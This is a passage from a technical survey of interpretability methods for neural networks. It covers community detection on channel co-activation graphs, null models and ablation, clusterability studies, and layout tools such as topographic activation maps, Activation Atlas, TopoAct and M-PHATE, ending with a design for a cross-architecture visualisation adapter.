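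In many programs, the resolution setting is a parameter γ that multiplies the expected weight subtracted in the modularity formula. A higher γ favours smaller communities. For two triangles joined by one edge, the triangles are the best division for any γ between about 0.29 and 2.33. Groups that persist over a wide range like this are less likely to be a product of the setting. *Hierarchical organization of critical brain dynamics* (2026) varies γ systematically and records how the communities change, which is also good practice for channel graphs.

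The results of *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* show how much the choice of method can matter. In the fully trained OLMo, stronger amplification of boundary units appeared in fewer layers with InfoMap than with any of the other three methods. In Llama, it appeared in 47% of layers with InfoMap but only 3% with signed Leiden at γ = 1. Neither method was consistently more sensitive, so an analyst cannot correct for the choice by treating one as always stricter.

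*The Confusion is Real* (2026) follows a convention, which it credits to Newman, that a modularity above 0.3 indicates meaningful communities. This threshold is too lenient for co-activation graphs. Modularity compares the number of edges within a division's groups with the average for the same division in random graphs, but the algorithm searches for the division with the highest modularity. Even a random graph with an average of ten edges per node usually has a division with a modularity of about 0.3.

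A graph of the whole network can pass the same threshold even if its communities are just the layers. Suppose a network has four layers of 50 channels, and every pair of channels correlates at 0.4 within a layer and 0.1 between layers. With each layer as a community, 57% of the edge weight lies inside communities, compared with an expected 25%, so Q is 0.32. Dropping correlations below 0.3 removes every edge between layers and raises Q to 0.75. In both cases, the communities contain no information beyond the layer labels.

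Residual networks can produce the same effect by stage. Within a stage, feature maps share a resolution and the stream carries channels from block to block, so channels correlate more strongly within a stage than across stages. The analyst should therefore compare the communities with the layers and stages before naming them. Normalised mutual information is a convenient measure, which is 0 for unrelated divisions and 1 for identical ones. A stricter correction replaces the expected weight in the modularity formula with the average weight between the two channels' layers. In the four-layer example, every pair then has its expected weight, and Q falls to 0.

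### Shared responses to a class

Suppose a dataset has ten equally frequent classes. Two channels respond with a mean of 1 to the same class and 0 to the other nine, each with independent noise of standard deviation 0.3. The class response contributes a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to each channel, and the noise contributes 0.3² = 0.09. Only the class response contributes to the covariance, so the correlation is

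r = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5

Within any single class, the channels vary only through their independent noise, so the correlation is 0.

Neuroscientists separate these two kinds of relation by showing an animal each stimulus many times. Signal correlation is the correlation between two neurons' average responses across the stimuli. Noise correlation is the correlation between their deviations from those averages when the same stimulus is repeated. The two channels above have a signal correlation of 1 and a noise correlation of 0.

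A trained image classifier normally gives identical activations each time it processes the same image, so analysts use different images of the same class in place of repeated stimuli. They subtract each channel's class average from its activations and correlate what remains. The remainder includes the effects of pose, lighting and background, so it isn't noise in the ordinary sense. For example, two channels that both respond to grass can correlate within the class "horse" because some horse images show more grass than others. The result also depends on how broad the labels are. Within a broad class such as "dog", two channels that respond to terriers will still correlate.

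The table keeps the class responses and noise levels from the example but changes how the channels are related.

| Pair | Correlation over all images | Correlation of class averages | Correlation within classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same class, independent noise | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| Same class, noise correlates at −0.8 | 0.10 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Different classes, noise correlates at 0.8 | 0.34 | −0.11 | 0.8 |

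A threshold of 0.3 on the overall correlation would keep the first and last pairs, even though they differ from each other. It would drop the middle pair because its two strong relations nearly cancel.

Channels can form well-separated communities just because they respond to the same class. If a layer has 100 channels, ten responding to each of ten classes, and all the noise is independent, a graph of positive correlations has ten separate communities and a modularity of 0.9. This supports the claim that the layer has channels for each class, but an analyst could learn as much by grouping the channels by the class that activates them most on average. A claim that the channels work together in some further way needs evidence from images of the same class.

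### Null models

The basic null model shuffles the images separately for each channel. Every channel keeps its distribution of activations, but the activations paired across channels no longer come from the same image. For positional scores, the analyst must move each feature map as a whole, because shuffling single positions would destroy the similarity between neighbouring positions and make chance correlations look much smaller than they are.

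With 1,000 images and 14×14 maps, a correlation of 0.02 could look like nine standard deviations from zero if every map position is treated as an independent sample, when it is well within chance. Shuffling whole maps between images preserves any tendency of the neurons to respond near the centre or the border, so the average shuffled score can be above zero. The analyst should compare the real score with that average.

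A stricter version shuffles images only within their class. In the example of two channels with the same preferred class, a full shuffle reduces the correlation from 0.5 to about 0, but a shuffle within classes leaves it at about 0.5, so the class response explains the whole correlation.

Each shuffle should go through the entire procedure, including edge selection and community detection. By chance alone, a result would beat all of 19 shuffles 5% of the time, and all of 99 shuffles 1% of the time. A fixed correlation threshold makes this test too easy to pass. With 10,000 images, almost no shuffled correlation would exceed 0.3, so the shuffled graph would have few or no edges, and the test would only confirm that some channels correlate. Keeping the same number of edges in both graphs gives a fairer comparison.

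Rewiring the edges at random is another common null model, but it works poorly for correlations. If channel A correlates at 0.8 with both B and C, then B and C must correlate at 0.28 or higher. Correlation graphs therefore contain many triangles for purely mathematical reasons, and a rewired graph loses most of them.

Analysts can test whether the groups come from training by repeating the analysis on an untrained network with the same architecture. The untrained OLMo already had informative communities in its residual stream. If the network uses batch normalisation, the analyst should first pass some images through the untrained copy to set the means and variances. Using several random initialisations is also better than using one.

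In *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026) report a comparable result for ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2 trained on CIFAR-100. They recorded each convolution's output before batch normalisation and the residual addition, and built two graphs of the channels in each layer. One graph connects channels whose activations overlap, and the other connects channels that together predict the network's margin for the correct class better than either does alone. The overlap graph was more modular at every depth, but the difference was already present at random initialisation, so training cannot be its only cause.

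Other properties did change with training. In the untrained ResNet-18, the channels that captured the most input variation also tended to be the most closely related to the margin, with a rank correlation of 0.71. By the end of training, the correlation had fallen to 0.22. In the trained networks, the groups found by clustering channels by overlap matched those found by clustering them by task information hardly more than expected by chance. Channels in a correlated community therefore do not necessarily share a role in the task.

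The usual null model for ablation is a random group of the same size from the same layer. Matching the groups for average activation is also worthwhile, as with Kwon and colleagues' circuits.

### Removing a group of channels

To ablate a group, researchers overwrite its activations and measure the change in the output. For a convolutional channel, they overwrite the whole feature map, since the same feature could otherwise still reach later layers from other positions.

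Replacing a channel's activations with zero is natural after a ReLU, but elsewhere zero can be an extreme value. If a residual stream channel has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5, zero is eight standard deviations below the mean, and later layers receive an input unlike any in training. The damage may then come from the unusual input rather than the lost information. Replacing the activations with the channel's mean removes the image-specific information but keeps the usual level, and using a separate mean for each position also preserves border effects. But the mean can also be unusual, since a channel that is 5 in a tenth of images and 0 in the rest has a mean of 0.5, a value it never takes.

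Copying the activations from another input avoids most of these problems. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compares this method with zero and mean replacement in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a language model. With all three methods, removing neurons linked to the domain under test lowered accuracy more than removing neurons linked to other domains. Copied activations lowered accuracy the most, as expected, because they push the model towards a wrong answer instead of only removing information.

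*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* reports a similar difference in networks that learned to navigate. In one network, setting a module's activations to a strongly negative value made the agent avoid moving along one axis, which cut the average reward by 36%. Negating the activations cut it by 73%, because the agent then moved the wrong way. Such a percentage is hard to interpret unless the author states the replacement value.

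In a residual network, the effect of an ablation also depends on where it is applied. For example, if a stream channel enters a block at 1.5, the block's branch adds 0.5 and the next block adds 0.4, the total is 2.4. If the next block still adds 0.4 after the ablation, removing the first branch's output leaves 1.9, while setting the channel to zero after the first addition leaves 0.4. Removing a branch's output tests what one block contributed, whereas zeroing the channel also erases what earlier blocks put there. Later blocks can write to the channel again, so removing it from an entire stage requires zeroing it after every addition.

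Later blocks can also compensate for the loss, although their weights stay fixed. Suppose a block adds half the difference between 2 and a stream channel's value. Normally the channel is at 2 and the block adds nothing. If an ablation sets the channel to 0, the block adds 1 and restores half of the loss. A small drop in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the network didn't use the channel. Measuring the change just after the ablation and again several blocks later can reveal this recovery.

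Channels in the same layer can also substitute for one another, which Safaai and colleagues call local replaceability. In all three architectures, their measures of input capture and overlap with other channels predicted more reliably than measures of task relevance which channels could be pruned. In VGG-16, however, the size of the weights was the best single predictor. A co-activation community contains the channels that overlap most, so removing them one at a time may do almost no damage even if the network needs the group. The analyst should therefore also remove the whole group together.

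### Clusterability and local specialisation

Two studies from 2021 set the pattern for much of this testing. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) used only the network's weights, not activations. In their graphs of convolutional networks, each channel is a node, and the edge between two channels in adjacent layers has a weight equal to the sum of the absolute weights in the filter slice connecting them. They adjusted the network's weights for batch normalisation and left out the input and the fully connected layers.

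They divided each graph into 12 groups and measured the normalised cut, which also appears in the earlier *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020):

n-cut = Σ (edge weight leaving group i) / (total edge weight at the nodes of group i)

Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives the average share of a group's edge weight that leaves the group, so a lower value means better separation. As a control, Filan and colleagues shuffled which pairs of channels the filter slices connect, 50 times for the smaller networks and 100 times for those trained on ImageNet. The table shows selected results. L2 regularisation penalises large weights, dropout switches off random units during training, and pruning removes most of the weights.

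| Network and training | n-cut | Mean n-cut after shuffling | Comparison with shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST, no regularisation | 10.69 | 10.67 | 0 of 5 networks beat all 50 |
| Small network, MNIST, L2 | 8.05 | 10.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Small network, MNIST, L2 and pruning | 10.75 | 9.76 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, dropout | 8.84 | 8.28 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, dropout and pruning | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |
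| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 7.90 | 8.51 | p = 0.01 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4.125 | 4.185 | p = 0.01 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 2.91 | 2.94 | p = 0.02 |

Clusterability depends on how the network was trained. Pruning made the VGG networks with dropout clusterable, but it removed clusterability from the small networks with L2 regularisation. In the ImageNet networks, the effect is statistically strong but small. In ResNet-50, an average of 34.4% of a group's edge weight leaves the group, compared with 34.9% after shuffling. Inception-V3 has the lowest n-cut, but its shuffled versions score nearly as low, so most of the separation between its groups comes from the architecture.

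Filan and colleagues also tested what drives clusterability in fully connected networks. Networks that failed to learn random images were no more clusterable than their shuffled versions, but all ten networks that memorised a smaller random set without dropout were more clusterable than theirs. Clusterability therefore accompanies fitting the data, even when the network has learned nothing general.

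Hod and colleagues tested whether such groups matter to the network by removing them. They divided each weight or correlation graph into 16 clusters (32 for ImageNet networks), then split every cluster by layer so that none would stand out only because it lay in an important layer. They treated a unit that feeds several layers through skip connections as a separate neuron for each layer it feeds.

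They then removed each group by setting all the weights into and out of it to zero, and compared the damage with the damage from removing the 19 matched random groups. The table gives the results for correlation graphs of whole networks. A Fisher statistic above 0.98 means unusually many groups ranked near the top for damage. An effect measure above 1 means removing the typical group did more damage than removing the average random one. The last column applies the same measure to the range of damage across classes, which would be high if groups served particular classes.

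| Network | Fisher statistic for accuracy | Effect on accuracy | Effect on class range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 1.73 | 1.08 | 0.54 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.40 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.89 | 1.13 | 0.86 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.30 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

A group with an effect of 1.13 does about 30% more damage than the average random group. In ResNet-18, the typical group did slightly less damage than a random one, but more groups than expected were highly damaging. Clustering may produce this pattern without specialisation by putting very active channels in one group and nearly silent ones in another, which would make some groups unusually harmful and others unusually harmless. Comparing the groups with random groups matched for activity would test this explanation.

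Redundant channels could also explain part of the result, because channels that do the same thing correlate. Hod and colleagues therefore repeated the test on VGG networks trained without dropout or L2 regularisation, which they expected to have less redundancy. The Fisher statistic rose from 1.40 to 1.48 for the correlation graphs and fell from 1.50 to 1.27 for the weight graphs. Redundancy is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but it could still explain individual groups.

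Both studies also used tasks that divide naturally into parts to test whether a method finds the groups expected. They gave fully connected networks images of two half-width digits side by side, each labelled with the last digit of the two digits' sum. Almost all of the first-layer clusters that Hod and colleagues show responded mainly to one half of the image. However, a method can fail this kind of test because the network never formed the expected groups. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) trained networks on four independent functions at once. The networks developed separate groups of connections when the noise in each neuron grew with its activation, but not when the noise was constant.

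### Newer tests of modularity

Recent work relies more on double dissociation, a standard from neuroscience. Removing one group should impair performance on task A but not task B, and removing another should do the reverse. This pattern would show that neither group is simply important for every task, which a drop in overall accuracy cannot show.

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) applied this test to recurrent networks that had learned 11 simple cognitive tasks. They compared two of the tasks: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. They looked for separate groups of neurons and for separate subspaces, which are sets of directions that can each involve every neuron. They then set each group or subspace to zero at every time step and scored how selectively this impaired the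 two tasks.

| Activation function | Groups of neurons | Subspaces after a rotation | Subspaces after a general linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

The tanh networks cannot be usefully divided by neuron, yet their tasks depend on partly separate directions. A co-activation graph of raw units could therefore find no groups in a network that is modular along other directions. The comparison somewhat favours subspaces, because a rotation has far more adjustable parameters than a list of neurons. Saha and colleagues guard against this by evaluating the ablations on held-out data.

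They also report separate subspaces for content and style in vision models, but they don't show that the network's later layers use the two kinds of information separately. They trained the subspaces to bring together images with the same content or the same style, then checked which images were nearest neighbours in each. This shows only that the information can be separated.

*Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) looks for modules among individual weights in networks trained on a few distinct rules. It extracts the weights that matter most for one rule and tests them on that rule and the others without the rest of the network. In both fully connected networks and a small transformer, the extracted sets kept more of their accuracy on their own rule than on the others. Modules are easier to define for a few distinct rules than for a photograph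 classifier's 1,000 classes, which share edges, textures and parts.

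## Drawing units from layers of different shapes

To draw a map of a network, the analyst has to choose a position for every channel, because channels have no inherent position. Swapping two channels, along with the matching weights in the next layer, leaves the network's function unchanged, so channel 7 is no closer to channel 8 than to channel 200. Layers also differ in shape. In the 50-layer residual network, the stream goes from 256 channels with 56×56 maps to 2,048 channels with 7×7 maps. Drawing all the edges doesn't help, because even a thresholded graph such as Horta and colleagues' can have more than 180,000.

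### Topographic activation maps

Neuroscientists often draw brain activity as a coloured map of the head, with each electrode in its real position. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps*, Krug, Ratul and colleagues (2022) make similar maps of a network's layers by placing neurons with similar activity near each other.

The method averages each neuron's activation over each group of inputs, such as a class, and subtracts the neuron's average over all groups. It then places neurons with similar results close together and uses the same positions for every group. On a group's map, a neuron is red if it is more active than average for that group, blue if it is less active and white if there is no difference. Interpolation fills the space between neurons with colour.

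The layout therefore depends only on group averages, so two neurons can lie side by side just because they prefer the same class.

Krug and colleagues compared 11 layouts. Six of them use different basic methods:

- A self-organising map is a grid of cells trained so that neighbouring cells are similar. Each neuron goes to the cell it matches best.
- The graph method connects the 7.5% most similar pairs of neurons, links any separate pieces, and draws the result with a force-directed algorithm.
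- Principal component analysis, t-SNE and UMAP each project the group averages onto two dimensions.
- Particle swarm optimisation treats neurons as particles. Similar neurons attract each other, and a second force spreads all the neurons evenly.

The other five layouts start from one of the first five methods and then apply only the spreading force. For two neurons at distance d, this force is

1.5/(d + 1)³ − 15e^(−d/2)

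where a positive value means attraction. With these constants, neurons repel each other until they are about 24 units apart. The step fills gaps in the picture but also changes the distances that the first method calculated.

Krug and colleagues first judged the layouts by eye on a 128-neuron layer trained on MNIST. They wanted round, evenly filled maps with continuous regions of similar activity. The self-organising map split sets of co-active neurons into several regions. t-SNE left gaps, which interpolation filled with the colour of the nearest neurons, so a minority of highly active neurons looked like a majority. The layouts with a spreading force looked best.

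They then measured the quality of those layouts in two ways. They blurred or shrank each map and calculated how much it changed, since a map with smooth regions should change little. They also counted the red and blue regions and measured their average size, preferring a few large regions. In a convolutional layer, UMAP followed by spreading did best on every measure. In the fully connected layer, UMAP and t-SNE, each followed by spreading, did best. Starting the particle swarm from random positions gave poor maps in both layers.

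These measures give higher scores to maps that are easy to read, but a map can have large, smooth regions and still separate some neurons from those most similar to them. Krug and colleagues repeated each layout 100 times to see whether its quality was stable, but they don't report whether the same neurons stayed neighbours.

For convolutional layers, the method averages each channel's whole feature map over a group and compares channels position by position. VGG16's second max-pooling layer has 56×56 maps for a 224-pixel image, so seven groups give 21,952 numbers per channel. The colour shows only the average over the map, so a channel whose positive and negative differences cancel appears white. When objects appear in different places in different images, averaging over a group also blurs the feature maps and makes the positions less meaningful. Krug and colleagues acknowledge that their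 maps may not represent large feature maps well.

### Finding errors and bias

Krug and colleagues planted wrong labels to test whether the maps reveal them. They relabelled 90% of the "T-shirt/top" images in the Fashion MNIST test set as "trouser", then drew separate maps for the correctly and wrongly classified images of each class. The map for wrongly classified "trousers" closely resembled the one for correctly classified T-shirts, which pointed to the planted error.

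In a second test, Krug and colleagues relabelled 90% of the zeros in MNIST's training data as ones. For images of zeros, the maps of correct and wrong classifications were then almost the same. But the same pattern appeared without any wrong labels when a network couldn't separate two classes, such as sneakers and ankle boots. They also knew which errors to look for. A table of true and predicted labels would have revealed the first error more directly, by showing hundreds of "trousers" classified as T-shirts. The maps are more useful for examining how the network represents such images once the analyst has found them.

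Krug and colleagues also used the maps to study bias, with VGG16 and FairFace, a collection of face photographs balanced by race, gender and age. At the second max-pooling layer, the maps for the seven race categories were easier to tell apart than maps for seven random groups. The researchers conclude that a classifier built on these activations could easily learn to treat the categories differently, though it need not.

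Krug, Olson and Stober extended this work in 2023 in *Visualizing Bias in Activations of Deep Neural Networks as Topographic Maps*. They added a deeper layer, the groupings by gender and age, and a new quality measure called size-weighted convexity:

quality = Σ (region's share of the map's area) × (length of its convex hull / its perimeter)

The convex hull is the shortest loop around the region, so the second factor is near 1 for a compact region and lower for a ragged one. If a map has a compact region covering 40% of it, with a factor of 1, and a ragged region covering 30%, with a factor of 0.5, its quality is 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55. Krug and colleagues chose this measure because it best matched their expectations for a set of maps they had made by hand.

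In the deeper layer, the maps for the Black and Indian categories were very similar, as were those for East Asian, Southeast Asian and Latino Hispanic. The maps for similar ages also resembled each other. The maps for women and men were almost exact opposites, but this is expected because subtracting the overall average from two equally large groups leaves each with half the difference between them, with opposite signs. The strength of the colours is more informative, and in the deeper layer it was greater for women and men than for random groups.

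The random groups rule out sampling noise but not other differences between the photographs. If one category's images were darker on average, its map would differ from the others even if faces had no effect on the network's activations. An analyst could test this by matching the groups for brightness and background. Reading the maps by eye is also imprecise. The 2022 paper describes the Black and Indian maps as particularly similar at the second max-pooling layer, but the follow-up describes each category as having its own pattern there.

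### Training filters to lie on a grid

An alternative is to give the filters positions before training. Krug and Stober (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition with Learned Topographic Filter Maps*, arranged layers of 256 filters in 16×16 grids and layers of 2,048 filters in 64×32 grids. An extra term in the training loss encouraged each filter to resemble the others in its 3×3 neighbourhood, with closer neighbours counting more. Krug and Stober describe minimising cosine similarity, which would make neighbours less alike, so they presumably mean cosine distance.

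Krug and Stober hoped that each speech sound would activate its own region of the grid, but some sounds strongly activated many regions. When they generated inputs that maximised the response of a sound's most active region, these inputs had no pattern typical of that sound. They suggest constraining activations instead of weights, which makes sense because filters with different weights can still respond to the same inputs.

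They write that the constraint hardly affects performance but give no accuracy figures. The approach also requires training the network from the start, so it does not work on existing models. Their later topographic maps avoid this by calculating the layout after training.

### What distance on the page means

In some pictures each point is a unit, which is a column of the activation table, and in others each point is an input, which is a row. For a layer with 512 channels, a picture of units has 512 points, but a picture of inputs can have a million. Only a picture of units shows directly which channels respond together.

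| Picture | What it places | What closeness means |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted correlation matrix | Units | Little, since the colour of each cell gives the score |
| Force-directed graph | Units | Many shared connections, roughly |
| Topographic activation map | Units | Similar group averages, before the spreading step |
| Activation Atlas | Patches of images | Similar activation vectors, mainly over short distances |
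| TopoAct | Clusters of image patches | Nothing by itself, since the edges show which clusters overlap |

A sorted correlation matrix is a grid with one row and one column per channel, where each cell is coloured by the pair's score. Sorting the channels by community makes the communities appear as blocks along the diagonal. The matrix shows every pair, and a layer of 512 channels fits on a screen with one pixel per pair. But the order within and between blocks is partly arbitrary. Sorting can also make noise look structured, because it groups channels that correlate by chance. To check for this, the analyst can choose the order using half of the images and colour the matrix using the other half, which makes blocks created by noise fade.

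A force-directed graph pulls connected nodes together and pushes all nodes apart. In the Fruchterman–Reingold algorithm, which Krug and colleagues used for their graph method, the attraction between two connected nodes is d²/k and the repulsion between any two nodes is k²/d, where d is the distance between them and k is a chosen spacing. Two connected nodes on their own settle at a distance of k. In a larger graph, each node's position depends on all the forces acting on it, so unconnected nodes can end up side by side. A node's position can also fail to match its community, as with the "bag" node in Horta and colleagues' graph. Krug and colleagues discard the similarity values once they have chosen the edges, so an edge between nearly identical neurons pulls no harder than one between neurons whose similarity is just above the cut-off.

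### Activation Atlas

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* maps inputs by arranging one activation vector per image with UMAP. It then divides the layout into a grid and averages the vectors in each cell. For each cell, it uses optimisation to generate an image that would produce roughly the average vector, and it labels the cell with the class that vector supports most.

The article tests the method most directly by comparing pairs of classes. For "grey whale" and "great white shark", the comparison revealed a group of activations that seemed to respond both to a shark's teeth and to the red stitching on a baseball. Adding a small baseball to a picture of a grey whale changed the network's classification to "great white shark". Across ten such combinations, each tested on 1,000 images, the added patch produced the intended class about two times in five. Choosing the best corner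 and size for each image raised this to about half.

These results support the labels and the generated images more than the layout. The horizontal axis in the comparison pictures measures how much more an activation supports one class than the other, while UMAP's axes have no such meaning. The article also traces paths across the atlas, such as from water to beach to cliffs, but notes that a smooth path on the page may not be smooth among the original activations.

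Grid size also matters because a large cell can average dissimilar vectors and hide an important feature. The article reports that true clustering methods gave less interpretable images, though this was a subjective judgement.

### TopoAct

*TopoAct* (2019), an interactive system by Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues, avoids averaging on the page by forming clusters among the original activation vectors. It samples one position from each of 300,000 images and builds what topologists call a mapper graph:

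1. Calculate the length of each activation vector and divide the range of lengths into 70 overlapping intervals.
2. Within each interval, find clusters of nearby vectors with DBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions and leaves isolated points out.
3. Draw each cluster as a node, and connect two nodes if they share any vectors. Clusters from neighbouring intervals can share vectors because the intervals overlap.

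Rathore and colleagues look for branches and loops in these graphs. In one layer of InceptionV1, a node with images of rugby players, elephants and wigs splits into two branches, one for animal legs and one for human faces. t-SNE and UMAP scatter the same vectors across the plot.

To check that the split was real, they applied principal component analysis to about 86,000 vectors in the surrounding region, and the vectors from the two branches formed distinct clusters. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because TopoAct had already selected groups of vectors that lie close together, and such groups would probably stand out from their surroundings whether or not they formed a branch.

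The settings also affect the result. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Rathore and colleagues found a split between horses and deer using 40 intervals with 20% overlap, and a split between frogs and cats in the same layer using 100 intervals with 40% overlap. They acknowledge that users may adjust the settings until they see what they expect, and that no automatic method yet solves this problem. The layer's name, "4.1.bn2", suggests that they recorded the last block's branch output before the addition, so the residual stream might show different splits.

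Purvine and colleagues tested such graphs more systematically on ResNet-18. In the last convolutional layer, sampling one random position per image gave much the same branches as using all positions, and the branches remained when the images had mild noise. Classes were less separated in earlier layers. Purvine and colleagues report that the separation appeared one layer earlier when they sampled positions in the foreground, but the survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) finds that the experiments don't clearly show this.

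The measure of class separation was node purity, defined as 1 divided by the number of classes in a node. A node with 99 deer and one horse has a purity of 0.5, the same as a node with 50 of each. Smaller nodes tend to contain fewer classes, so purity can rise with depth just because the nodes shrink. Shuffling the class labels among the vectors without changing the nodes would show what purity to expect from node size alone.

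### Keeping layouts comparable

Two layouts are easiest to compare if they contain the same units. Each channel of a residual stream keeps the same index between projection shortcuts, so one layout can serve a whole stage. For the 50-layer network, four layouts with 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels cover the outputs of all 16 blocks.

The analyst can fit one layout for a stage by standardising each channel's activations within every block, joining them into one long column per channel, and placing channels with similar columns close together. This layout can show either the stream or the branch outputs of each block, though the branch outputs better show what each block adds. Channels inside a branch need a separate layout. With zero-padded shortcuts, old channels can keep their places in the next stage, so only the new channels need positions.

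Neurons can also keep the same positions across training steps. Krug and colleagues saved a small MNIST network after each of its 1,875 training batches, calculated a layout from the final state and used it for all the earlier ones. Regions began to appear after about 20 batches, and little changed after about 500. However, a layout fitted to the final state will usually make that state look the most orderly, even if earlier states were equally organised in a different way. Repeating the analysis with a layout fitted to an early state would show how much of the apparent progress comes from the choice of layout.

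Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks*, instead place every unit at every epoch, or pass through the training data, in a single picture. Their method, M-PHATE, standardises each unit's activations over a sample of p inputs. The squared distance between two units with correlation r is then

distance² = 2p(1 − r)

so strongly correlated units are close. M-PHATE links units to each other within an epoch and links each unit to itself across epochs. It then simulates random walks along these links and places points close together if walks from them tend to reach the same places. *Multiway Multislice PHATE* (2024) adapts the approach to recurrent networks. For a convolutional network, the analyst would first have to pool each channel.

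Gigante and colleagues tested the layout on a fully connected network with 192 hidden units. They measured neighbourhood preservation, the share of a unit's k nearest neighbours in the original data that are also among its k nearest in the layout. In a random layout, the expected share within an epoch is k/191.

| Layout | Same epoch, k = 10 | Same epoch, k = 40 | Same unit across epochs, k = 10 |
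|---|---|---|---|
| M-PHATE | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| t-SNE with M-PHATE's links | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary PHATE | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Ordinary t-SNE | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| Expected by chance | 0.05 | 0.21 | not calculated |

Within an epoch, the ordinary methods preserve a unit's nearest neighbours about as well as chance. M-PHATE does better, but it preserves on average only 2.6 of the ten nearest. Its smooth paths through training result partly from the links between a unit's own states, so their smoothness is not evidence that units change gradually. The speed at which units move is more informative, and its correlation with the rate of change in the network's validation loss was 0.81.

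If the analyst has already fitted two layouts separately, Procrustes alignment can remove differences that have no meaning. It shifts, rotates, reflects and rescales one layout to minimise

Σ ‖xᵢ − (s·yᵢR + t)‖²

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the positions of the same item in the two layouts, s is a scale factor, R is a rotation or reflection and t is a shift. The remaining distance needs a baseline, because two runs on the same data also differ. If layouts of two layers differ by 0.25 after alignment and two runs on one layer differ by 0.22, the picture gives little evidence that the layers differ.

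An analyst can align two pictures only if they contain matching items. Pictures of inputs can always meet this requirement, even across layers of different widths or different models, if the analyst uses the same images each time. The Activation Atlas has no such alignment, so similar features appear in unrelated places in different layers, and according to its article, atlases of two slightly different models are hard to compare. To align pictures of units from different models, the analyst must first match the channels. In the later layers of Li and colleagues' networks, most channels had no close match, so any alignment there would rest on few reliable pairs.

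Colours need a common scale too. Krug and colleagues set the ends of their scale to the largest value in each layer or experiment, so the same dark red could mean 0.2 in one layer and 5 in another. A series of training steps should use one range throughout. Random groups should share the real groups' scale, as they do in the bias follow-up, because otherwise their small differences would look as vivid as those of the real groups. When layers have different activation ranges, dividing each channel's values by its standard deviation makes the colours easier to compare.

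### How a layout can mislead

t-SNE can produce clumps from pure noise, particularly when its perplexity setting, which controls roughly how many neighbours it considers, is low. Before interpreting a cluster, the analyst should therefore run shuffled activations through the same procedure. Communities should come from the original scores, with the layout used only to display them. If a community appears scattered on the page, the scores are the better guide.

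UMAP, t-SNE and force-directed layouts can also change with the random seed. One simple check is to run the layout ten times with different seeds and count how often each pair of channels are among each other's ten nearest neighbours. Pairs that are close in only two or three runs are not reliable neighbours, even if they look close in the published picture.

| What appears in the picture | Possible cause | Check |
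|---|---|---|
| Separate clusters | The projection or its settings | Shuffle the activations and repeat the layout |
| Two neighbouring channels | The random seed, or too little room on the page | Repeat with other seeds and look up the pair's original score |
| A wide gap between clusters | t-SNE and UMAP distort long distances | Compare the average scores within and between the clusters |
| A large red region | Interpolation around a few isolated channels | Draw the channels as points and count them |
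| A clear image in an atlas cell | An average of unlike vectors | Measure the spread within the cell and try a finer grid |
| A branch or loop in a mapper graph | Settings chosen after seeing the result | Fix the settings in advance and repeat on new images |
| Regions that sharpen during training | A layout fitted to the final state | Fit the layout to an earlier state |
| A strong difference between layers | Separate colour scales | Redraw both layers with one scale |

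## Making one visualisation tool work across architectures

The visualisations described so far need little more than a table of activations, with one row per input and one column per unit. One tool can therefore serve many architectures if it separates the adapter, which turns each recording point into columns of the table, from the views, which draw the table without any information about layer types. The adapter is the harder part, because ordinary recording software can return the wrong values without an error message.

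### What the adapter does

At each recording point, the adapter copies the activations and labels each axis of the array as inputs, units or positions. It then reduces the values across positions to one number per unit and adds these to the table as columns. For each column, it also stores the layer, the residual stream (if any), the resolution of the original map, the signs its values can take and the reduction used.

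The views use this metadata for choices that would otherwise depend on the layer type. The sign shows whether zero is a sensible threshold, and the stream shows which columns are repeated recordings of one channel. The resolution shows whether two channels need resizing before a position-by-position comparison.

The adapter needs labelled axes because an array's shape doesn't show what its axes mean. PyTorch, a neural network library, stores a convolutional layer's output in the order image, channel, row, column. A vision transformer's output usually has the order image, token, coordinate. An example in PyTorch's *Feature extraction for model inspection* reads the number of channels from the second axis, which is correct for the residual network in the example but would give the number of tokens in a transformer.

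### ResNet-18 as an example

PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet* builds ResNet-18 from four stages of two residual blocks each. The table shows what the adapter records after each block for 224×224-pixel images.

| Stage | Channels per block | Map size | Columns from both blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 56×56 | 128 |
| 2 | 128 | 28×28 | 256 |
| 3 | 256 | 14×14 | 512 |
| 4 | 512 | 7×7 | 1,024 |

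The eight block outputs give 1,920 columns and 1,842,240 pairs. With four-byte numbers, the table for 1,000 images takes up about 7.7 megabytes, while the full feature maps would take up 3 gigabytes. The adapter should therefore pool each map immediately unless the analyst wants positional scores.

The second block of every stage has an identity shortcut, so the 1,920 columns contain two recordings of each of the 960 stream channels. If the metadata includes each column's stream, a view can mark or hide the 960 pairs that link a channel to itself.

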